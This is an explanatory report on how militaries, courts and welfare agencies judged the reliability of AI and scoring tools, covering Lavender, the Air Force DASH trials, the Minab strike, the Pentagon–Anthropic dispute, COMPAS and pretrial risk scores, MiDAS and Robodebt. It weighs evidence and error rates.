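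Human review could not have removed many of these errors. One of Abraham's sources spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man, and this check would not catch a man marked by mistake.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully verify such reports unless the military gives them access to its systems. It also argues that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

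If Abraham's sources are right, the army may not have overestimated Lavender, since it measured an error rate of about 10 percent and used the system anyway. The objection is then mostly moral and legal, because a commander who accepts that one name in ten is wrong has decided how many wrongful deaths to tolerate, and better measurement would not have changed that. Officers would have overestimated Lavender if they kept assuming it was 90 percent accurate after conditions had changed, but no independent evaluation exists to settle whether they did.

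### Did early doubts about AI planners go too far?

Once staff have a target, they must match it with an aircraft and a weapon and plan the attack. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three short trials, known as DASH, in which software teams built AI tools for this work and the Air Force compared the tools with human staff.

Officials gave two different accounts of the second trial. Major General Robert Claude told reporters in September that the tools had written 10 plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to write three. But some of the machine plans would not have worked. He gave the example of one that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this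 are harder to catch than absurd ones. Days before Claude spoke, the Air Force had said in its press release that the software was about as accurate as humans. It added that one change to one algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

Both accounts can be true if the human plans were flawed as well. General Claude gave no figure for the human plans, so nobody could tell whether the machines had done badly by comparison. In the third trial, judges found 97 percent of the best tools' plans workable but only 48 percent of the human ones, according to Nellis Air Force Base, which hosted the trials.

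| Trial | Speed | Machine plans | Human plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Machines about 7 times as fast | No more mistakes than humans | No figure published |
| Second | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | 70 percent valid in one case | No figure published |
| Third | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97 percent workable (best tools) | 48 percent workable |

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the officer in charge also said his team had seen no hallucinations (invented facts) in the third trial. Anyone who had concluded in September 2025 that AI could not write sound battle plans would have had to reconsider within months. General Claude had not drawn that conclusion. He blamed the errors partly on the teams having had only two weeks to write the software, and he expected later versions to do better.

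The 97 percent figure also deserves some suspicion. The Air Force office that promotes these tools ran the trial, which compared the best software with ordinary staff. The published summary leaves out how the judges decided which plans were workable and whether they knew which ones came from machines. Favouritism probably doesn't explain all of the 49-point gap, but in a war the tools would also face situations that their developers had not prepared for.

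A large volume of output is harder to check. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Even if 97 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 180 would not be. Staff need only one good plan per problem, so they could ignore most of the output if they can recognise a bad plan when they pick one. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, told a conference he wants to start with tasks narrow enough for officers to know roughly what the answer should look like. His approach limits the harm from overestimating a tool, but it leaves the larger tasks, where speed might help most, for later.

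### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to a reconstruction by AP (2026). Because Maven had helped choose targets that day, more than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had picked the school.

Most of the evidence so far suggests that the school was hit because of old intelligence. The building had been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relays the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry, first reported by the New York Times, that the United States was responsible and that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official told AP that an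 American analyst had recognised the building as a school as much as seven years earlier, but the people developing targets did not know.

In July, CNN's sources added that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that these warnings appeared in the platform used to develop targets (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If so, the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which is the reverse of automation bias.

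Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who said people were at fault. Investigators examined whether AI models had contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest, and officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare calls AI's role unclear, though he also writes that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

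AI could have contributed without making a mistake. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets staff produce targets faster than people can validate them. That is plausible for a day with more than 1,000 strikes, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the staff who do such checks by shrinking the Pentagon office responsible for protecting civilians. The cuts stopped the office from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that US forces must not strike. A former official from the office told AP that the lists were already known to be out of date.

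In September, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The US government rejected their report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Egypt Independent reported that the Pentagon's investigator had submitted a first version of his findings in April, but that Central Command held on to it. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

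It has therefore not been established that AI contributed, so Minab can't count as a case of officials overestimating it. Even a flawless image recogniser might not have saved the school if the database still listed the building as part of a base.

### The seller who asked for limits

While preparing for this war, the Pentagon was arguing with Anthropic about what Claude could be used for. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and that Anthropic refused.

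In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei argued against autonomous weapons largely because frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to select and engage targets with no human involved, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. With surveillance, he worried instead that AI would work too well, by assembling scattered public data into a complete picture of anyone's life.

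The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier setting the rules, and did not claim that Claude was reliable enough. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the matter, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the armed forces, Fortune (2026) reported. Thayer (2026) makes the buyer's case more soberly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that armed forces can't plan around a critical tool if its vendor reserves control over lawful uses. That argument is compatible with Amodei's view of the technology.

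On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hours later, Central Command used it for intelligence assessments and to identify targets in the strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The military evidently found Claude useful, and removing it would have taken months in any case.

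Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at a hearing in the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box". Amodei had argued that the model was too unreliable for one kind of weapon, but the judges suggested that its unpredictability, along with the government's distrust of the company, could justify treating the model as a risk to the department's systems.

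The courts have disagreed so far. In August a federal judge in California set aside the designation before her, calling the government's supporting record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a procurement security law. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

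We can't tell from this whether Pentagon officials overestimated Claude, because their demand for the freedom to use it didn't require any belief about how well it would aim a weapon. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but it risked a government contract by warning about the product's limits, so it was at least not exaggerating to make a sale. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved much more slowly than capability, which lends Amodei some support, but they tested customer service and office-style tasks, not weapons. Anthropic says it offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable and that the Pentagon did not accept. That research might have produced the measurements that neither side presented.

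## What did courts expect from scores that predict reoffending?

Supporters of risk scores expected that judges who knew which defendants were risky would jail fewer people without causing more crime. By 2019, courts in some or all counties of at least 35 American states used risk-assessment tools at sentencing (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). Many courts also used them to decide who should stay in jail before trial. The public evidence about these tools is much better than what armed forces have released about their own prediction software. Researchers have compared the scores with what defendants went on to do, and in several counties they randomised which cases came with a score.

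### How a record becomes a score

Almost all of these tools are weighted checklists. Developers use the records of past defendants to find which facts were associated with later arrests or convictions, then give each fact a number of points. Virginia's sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. Its checklist included age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Suppose being young added 10 points, having no job 8 and an earlier felony 5 (these numbers are invented). A defendant with all three would score 23 and, with a cut-off of 20, would not be recommended for an alternative to jail. The judge saw the recommendation as a tick box on the cover sheet. The score was a few pages later, and the forms did not give the probability that someone with that score would reoffend.

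COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), draws on answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains that COMPAS produces scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The scores are deciles, so a 10 places someone in the riskiest tenth of a comparison group. If hardly anyone in that group reoffends, most people with a 10 won't either.

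Researchers usually summarise a tool's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known ruling on these tools, gives 0.70 as the conventional standard.

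The AUC is useful for comparing tools because it doesn't depend on the cut-off or the base rate. For the same reason, a judge can't use it alone to work out how likely a high-scoring defendant is to reoffend. Suppose a tool has an AUC of 0.70, its cut-off wrongly flags 20 percent of non-reoffenders, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. It will correctly flag about 46 percent of reoffenders. The table applies these rates to 1,000 defendants, using base rates close to those of a Wisconsin county where about 28 percent of defendants were accused of a new crime and 6 percent of a new violent crime.

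| Per 1,000 defendants | Any new crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 280 | 60 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 129 | 28 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 144 | 188 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47 percent | 13 percent |

A judge who reads "high risk of violence" as "will probably be violent" would be wrong about most of the people this tool flags, even though the tool meets the conventional standard.

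Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a pretrial score predicts what will happen if the judge releases the defendant without bail, but the judge has to decide whether bail would change that outcome. Some high-scoring defendants would be arrested again with or without bail. For others, bail might make a new crime more likely, perhaps because they lose a job after a few weeks in jail. Even if the score were an exact probability, a judge couldn't use it to distinguish these people from defendants whose crimes bail would prevent.

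### What the Wisconsin court assumed about COMPAS

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. It also warned against using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long.

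The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not challenge the formula's accuracy because it was secret.

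The Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously upheld the sentence. It assumed that COMPAS would give judges more complete information, and it worried that many criminal justice decisions rested on intuition. The evidence it reviewed was mixed. A New York study had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found that the general scale reached 0.70 but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS as its statewide corrections tool in 2012 but had not completed a validation study there. The justices wrote that they were in no position to evaluate the science.

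Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" but had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

The court said that judges may use the scores for purposes such as setting the terms of supervision. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. It also required every sentencing report with COMPAS scores to carry these cautions:

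- Northpointe treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
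- The developers intended COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but none of them includes a number. A judge who believes that nine in ten "high-risk" defendants reoffend won't learn the real figure from them, and a judge told that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders won't learn by how much. The cautions can make judges trust a score less, but judges can't work out from them how much less, and a judge who already gave the score too little weight would then give it even less.

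Loomis's own case also gives little reason for confidence in warnings, since the judge had one in front of him when he cited the scores. The judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. If so, the case is a poor example of a mistaken belief leading to a decision. But people are bad at judging how they would have decided without information they had already seen, and his claim can't be tested. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that an appeal court would struggle to enforce.

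### Was COMPAS better than a guess?

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants, who had little or no experience of criminal justice, predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. On average, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. The majority answer of the 20 people who assessed each defendant was right 67 percent of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions also did about as well as COMPAS.

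Equivant replied that COMPAS calculates its risk score from six inputs, not 137, and that the other questions assess needs such as drug treatment. It also argued that the study confirmed COMPAS met the 0.70 standard. Neither point justifies a court's buying a secret formula when two facts from the defendant's file predict reoffending about as well.

The comparison with untrained people is weaker evidence. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly identical results, but the algorithms beat people in three other datasets. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, and people did worse without this feedback. Judges rarely find out soon after sentencing whether someone reoffended, so the original experiment probably overstated how well people would predict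 in a courtroom. Together, the two studies suggest that COMPAS was overpriced, but not that judges could predict just as well without any formula.

The best-known criticism of COMPAS concerned race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, according to *Algorithmic fairness*. Northpointe answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

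Both findings can be true if the groups have different rates of rearrest. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group are arrested again, and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the people who are arrested again, and 60 percent of its flags are correct. It will wrongly flag 200 of the 500 others in the first group (40 percent), but only 120 of the 700 in the second (17 percent). A court that asks a vendor whether its tool is "equally accurate" for all races can therefore get a truthful yes and still misunderstand how often the tool wrongly flags people who are not arrested again. The rearrest rates also depend partly on where police patrol.

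### Did judges with scores jail fewer people?

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that made judges consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared more than a million cases from before and after the law. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, and that it rose most among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. But by the start of 2016 more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that "judges were going back to their prior ways". The share of defendants who got out of jail at all rose much less, presumably because many would have paid their bail anyway. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also rose. Because the whole law took effect across the state at once, Stevenson could not completely separate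 the effect of the scores from that of the law's other changes.

Virginia adopted its scores for a different purpose, to free up prison beds. A 1994 reform had lengthened sentences for violent offenders, and the state wanted to make room by keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail. It introduced the checklist statewide in 2002, with a cut-off meant to identify the 25 percent at lowest risk. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

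Stevenson and Doleac studied the state's felony sentences from mid-1999 to mid-2004, excluding areas that had taken part in a pilot. They first compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who had almost the same score but got a different recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, though fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative got one.

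Stevenson and Doleac then compared the change in sentences for offenders who were eligible for the score with the change for those who were not. Overall, the scores did not reduce imprisonment among nonviolent offenders. Judges were more lenient to low scorers and harsher to high scorers, and the two effects cancelled out. If the scores had helped judges imprison the right people, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. *Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia's sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that use of the tool varied widely and that judges were divided about it.

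Researchers studying Kentucky and Virginia had to estimate what would have happened without the scores, because neither state chose at random which defendants got one. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could compare similar cases with and without a score. The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free tool that scores defendants using their age and criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff gave the judge the PSA printout if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd.

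Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial, each followed for 12 months. Their counts give these totals:

| | No score shown (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 705 (75 percent) | 705 (74 percent) |
| Missed a court date | 276 (29 percent) | 282 (30 percent) |
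| Accused of a new crime | 264 (28 percent) | 259 (27 percent) |
| Accused of a new violent crime | 49 (5 percent) | 60 (6 percent) |

Any of these differences could easily be due to chance. But a trial this size could have missed a real change of three or four percentage points in the release rate.

Although the totals were identical, the printout did move some of the judge's decisions towards the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of nearly the same data, found that the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30 percent of cases without the printout and about 24 percent with it. The judge made just as many mistakes either way, where a mistake means releasing a defendant who then offended or requiring cash bail from one who would not have offended. The researchers also estimated that if the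 county had followed the PSA automatically, it would have made more mistakes than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. Letting a large language model decide was also worse than the judge.

These results treat an unnecessary bail order and an unprevented crime as equally bad. Someone who thinks a violent crime is much worse than an unnecessary bail order would view the PSA's strictness more favourably. The way the judge saw the scores could also have affected the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges on the Dane County data to show that judges' biases can change the effect a trial measures. For example, a judge who sees scores in half of all cases might learn how defendants' traits affect them and apply that knowledge in the other half, which would make the scores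 look less influential than they are.

A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, had more favourable results. Imai, Shin and colleagues report on 9,855 defendants. The Utah judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge had been more lenient than it. When judges did not see the score, they demanded cash bail from about 80 percent of the defendants whom the PSA would have recommended for release without bail. Seeing the score reduced this to 72 percent. The published proportions imply that judges released 24 percent of all defendants without bail when they saw the score and 18 percent when they did not. About 17 percent of defendants whose judges saw the score were accused of a new crime within two years, compared with about 16 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

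This is the closest any of the four studies comes to what supporters had promised, although Utah judges who saw the score still overrode most of its recommendations for release. The PSA's scoring formula was the same in both states, but the recommendations also depended on local policy. The results suggest that a score can make unusually strict judges a little more lenient, and that a county whose judge already releases most people has less to gain.

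### Were the judges wrong to override the scores?

If judges predict badly, they miss a chance to improve outcomes each time they override a score. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made the strongest case for this view, using several years of bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. They estimated that it could cut missed court dates, which they called "crime" in their headline estimates, by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed court dates. Missing court was the only risk that judges were then supposed to consider under New York law. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent.

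Such a simulation lacks data on what jailed defendants would have done if released, and judges may have jailed them for reasons that aren't in the file, such as how they behaved in court. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and used the algorithm to select which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. In the simulation, crime fell further than it did under those stricter judges.

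Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang later examined real overrides of a bail algorithm and found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently partly because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. These results are evidence against the idea that judges in general have useful knowledge that the score leaves out.

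Stevenson and Doleac object that many overrides are not prediction errors. Virginia judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, who have high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime. A judge can know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that he is less to blame than a 40-year-old, or that prison would do him more harm. When Virginia adopted the scores, a young defendant's chance of going to prison or jail rose by 4 percentage points relative to an older defendant's. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found by simulation that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

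The same objection applies less strongly to bail, which is supposed to depend only on risk. Blame matters in sentencing because punishment is one of its purposes. A judge who grants bail to a risky teenager because of his youth departs from the official purpose of the decision, whether or not doing so is right.

Judges also have careers to protect, and several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime is worse for them than jailing someone who would not have. A low score helps them defend a release. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Her results are consistent with judges becoming less afraid of blame, which could happen without any change in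 what they believed about the defendant or the tool.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges trust scores too much or too little. In Loomis's case, a court approved a tool that it admitted it could not evaluate, so it trusted the tool more than it could justify. In everyday use, judges more often overrode the scores. Some of those overrides were probably poor predictions, while others reflected aims that no score measures. The clearer mistake belongs to the legislators and reformers who expected large savings from the scores without checking how judges would use them. The benefit of better prediction is also limited, since even a purpose-built model in Virginia explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

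### PATTERN and the cost of a wrong category

Legislators can stop officials from ignoring a score by writing it into law. Under the First Step Act of 2018, federal prisoners can earn credits towards an earlier move out of prison, but generally only those with a minimum or low risk score can use them. The Justice Department built a tool called PATTERN to calculate these scores and reported AUCs close to 0.8, well above the usual standard.

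NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 federal prisoners had nevertheless ended up in the wrong risk category. A review the department released in December 2021 found that PATTERN also overestimated the risk of general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, and underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some prisoners of colour. The department later adopted a corrected version of PATTERN.

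The high AUC did not rule out these errors, because it measures only how well a formula ranks people in the researchers' data. It can stay high while the tool overstates the risk of a whole group or puts the boundary between two categories in the wrong place. It also doesn't measure whether prison staff and computers have calculated each prisoner's score correctly. A Virginia judge who doubted a score could set it aside at the hearing, but a federal prisoner whose score was above the limit had to persuade a warden to make an exception.

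## Why did public agencies act on false alarms from software?

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to automatically accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and start taking their money, sometimes before they knew they had been accused. Australia's government billed hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients using a method that could not show what they owed. Police in Chicago answered about 50,000 gunfire alerts and found evidence of a gun crime after roughly one in eleven. All three governments held records that should have raised doubts much sooner.

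### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported. It followed if-then rules, called logic trees, that the agency wrote and a contractor coded. The judge in a later lawsuit called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*).

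The same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains how a wage mismatch led to a fraud finding. Employers reported wages by the quarter. The agency asked them for a weekly breakdown, but if an employer didn't provide one, MiDAS spread the total evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a cook earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. MiDAS would have assumed the cook earned $500 every week, including the eight weeks on benefits, and flagged the cook for possible fraud.

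MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking claimants whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had felt entitled to benefits. Anyone who ticked "I needed the money" got a fraud finding, even after answering no to the first question. Anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper got one too. MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so it also wrote to people who had stopped claiming long before. Its emails told them to check their online accounts but did not mention fraud. When letters came back undeliverable, it kept writing to the same address.

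Michigan law defines fraud as intentional, but MiDAS had no way to judge intent. The penalty for an overpayment of $500 or more was four times the overpayment. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, to repay $7,095 and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails, as someone no longer on benefits might well do. Grant Bauserman did appeal on time after the agency billed him $19,910, but it took his tax refund anyway, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency later concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money.

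### Why didn't staff catch the errors?

The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised it to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. In hindsight, that reluctance was a useful safeguard. Bridge Michigan, a news site, describes MiDAS as a $52 million system designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review.

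But CSG had suggested that an examiner review each decision MiDAS proposed, and that the questionnaire make clear that claimants had to answer. The agency instead let MiDAS decide many cases alone, and its new form did not warn people that failing to reply would count as fraud.

Staff still worked on some cases, and the people who sued eventually dropped their claim that human review hardly ever happened. But staff used the same logic trees as the software, so an examiner who had to find fraud whenever a form was missing couldn't correct the software for doing the same.

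### What "93 percent wrong" meant

In 2016 the state re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. It decided that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, were not fraud, according to the union newspaper Michigan Building Trades (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that this error rate applied to cases the computer had decided automatically. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a fuller review, which covered every fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed:

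| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85 percent (about 34,200) |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent (about 9,900) |

These percentages are the share of fraud findings that were later reversed, which is different from a false alarm rate. In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid the claimant but found no intent to defraud. MiDAS had therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud. A claimant overpaid by $1,000 would owe $1,000 without a fraud finding and $5,000 with one.

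The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to reply. Some of those claimants had presumably cheated, so the 85 percent figure is better read as the share of findings that lacked adequate evidence than as the share of people who were innocent. Other errors came from bad data. The Detroit Free Press obtained records pointing to a data-import fault that often left MiDAS without the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

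The benefit of human review is harder to measure. Investigators' decisions were reversed about half as often as the computer's, but investigators may have handled different kinds of cases. The agency later estimated that only 14.8 percent of all its fraud findings might have come from "auto-adjudication", although in 2017 it had counted 64 percent of the cases in the table as decided by the computer. The lower figure presumably uses a narrower definition, such as cases that no employee handled at any stage.

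### Who could have stopped MiDAS sooner?

The agency's leaders seem to have believed in the system. The court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* quotes Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in 2014, as saying that apart from occasional hiccups "it did what we thought it was to do". The head of the modernisation project testified that he had looked into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud and had not found this to be true. Both had been defendants in the lawsuit, so they had reason to describe their mistakes as honest.

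Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer and former director, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The agency could also have looked at its appeals, since Michigan's Auditor General found that the computer had been wrong in more than 90 percent of the appealed cases, according to WDET's *Levin*. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, but with a failure rate that high, the agency should have checked the other cases. The backlog of appeals was weaker evidence. FOX 17 (2016) reported that it peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, but it had started to grow before MiDAS went live.

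If staff had picked just 100 automatic findings at random in the first month and telephoned the claimants, an error rate anywhere near 85 percent would have been obvious.

Moffett-Massey accepted staff warnings that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, and she ordered its automatic decisions switched off in August 2015, four months after claimants sued. But she did not accept that a person had to make the findings. That September, a US Labor Department official told her that software was not allowed to decide fraud cases, and she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

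In a February 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review the old findings, and by August it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could also seek damages from the state. The parties then agreed on $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). More than 3,000 people were to share the money, according to Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*.

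The claimants fared worse in Cahoo's lawsuit. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court cleared Moffett-Massey and Geskey because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the agency's procedures violated clearly established law.

### How Robodebt created debts that did not exist

Australia's Department of Human Services used the same shortcut over a longer period. In a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. Entitlement depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the department averaged the income across fortnights.

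A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then have no work and claim benefits for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The worker reports everything correctly. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights.

| Each fortnight on benefits | Real earnings | Averaged earnings |
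|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights is A$5,850, but the worker owes none of it. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that the worker earned the same amount every fortnight, not from an arithmetic error. Payslips would disprove that assumption, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and few people keep payslips that long.

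Averaging works for someone who earns a steady wage all year. But an expert who reported to the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it is unlikely to be accurate for the many recipients who didn't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

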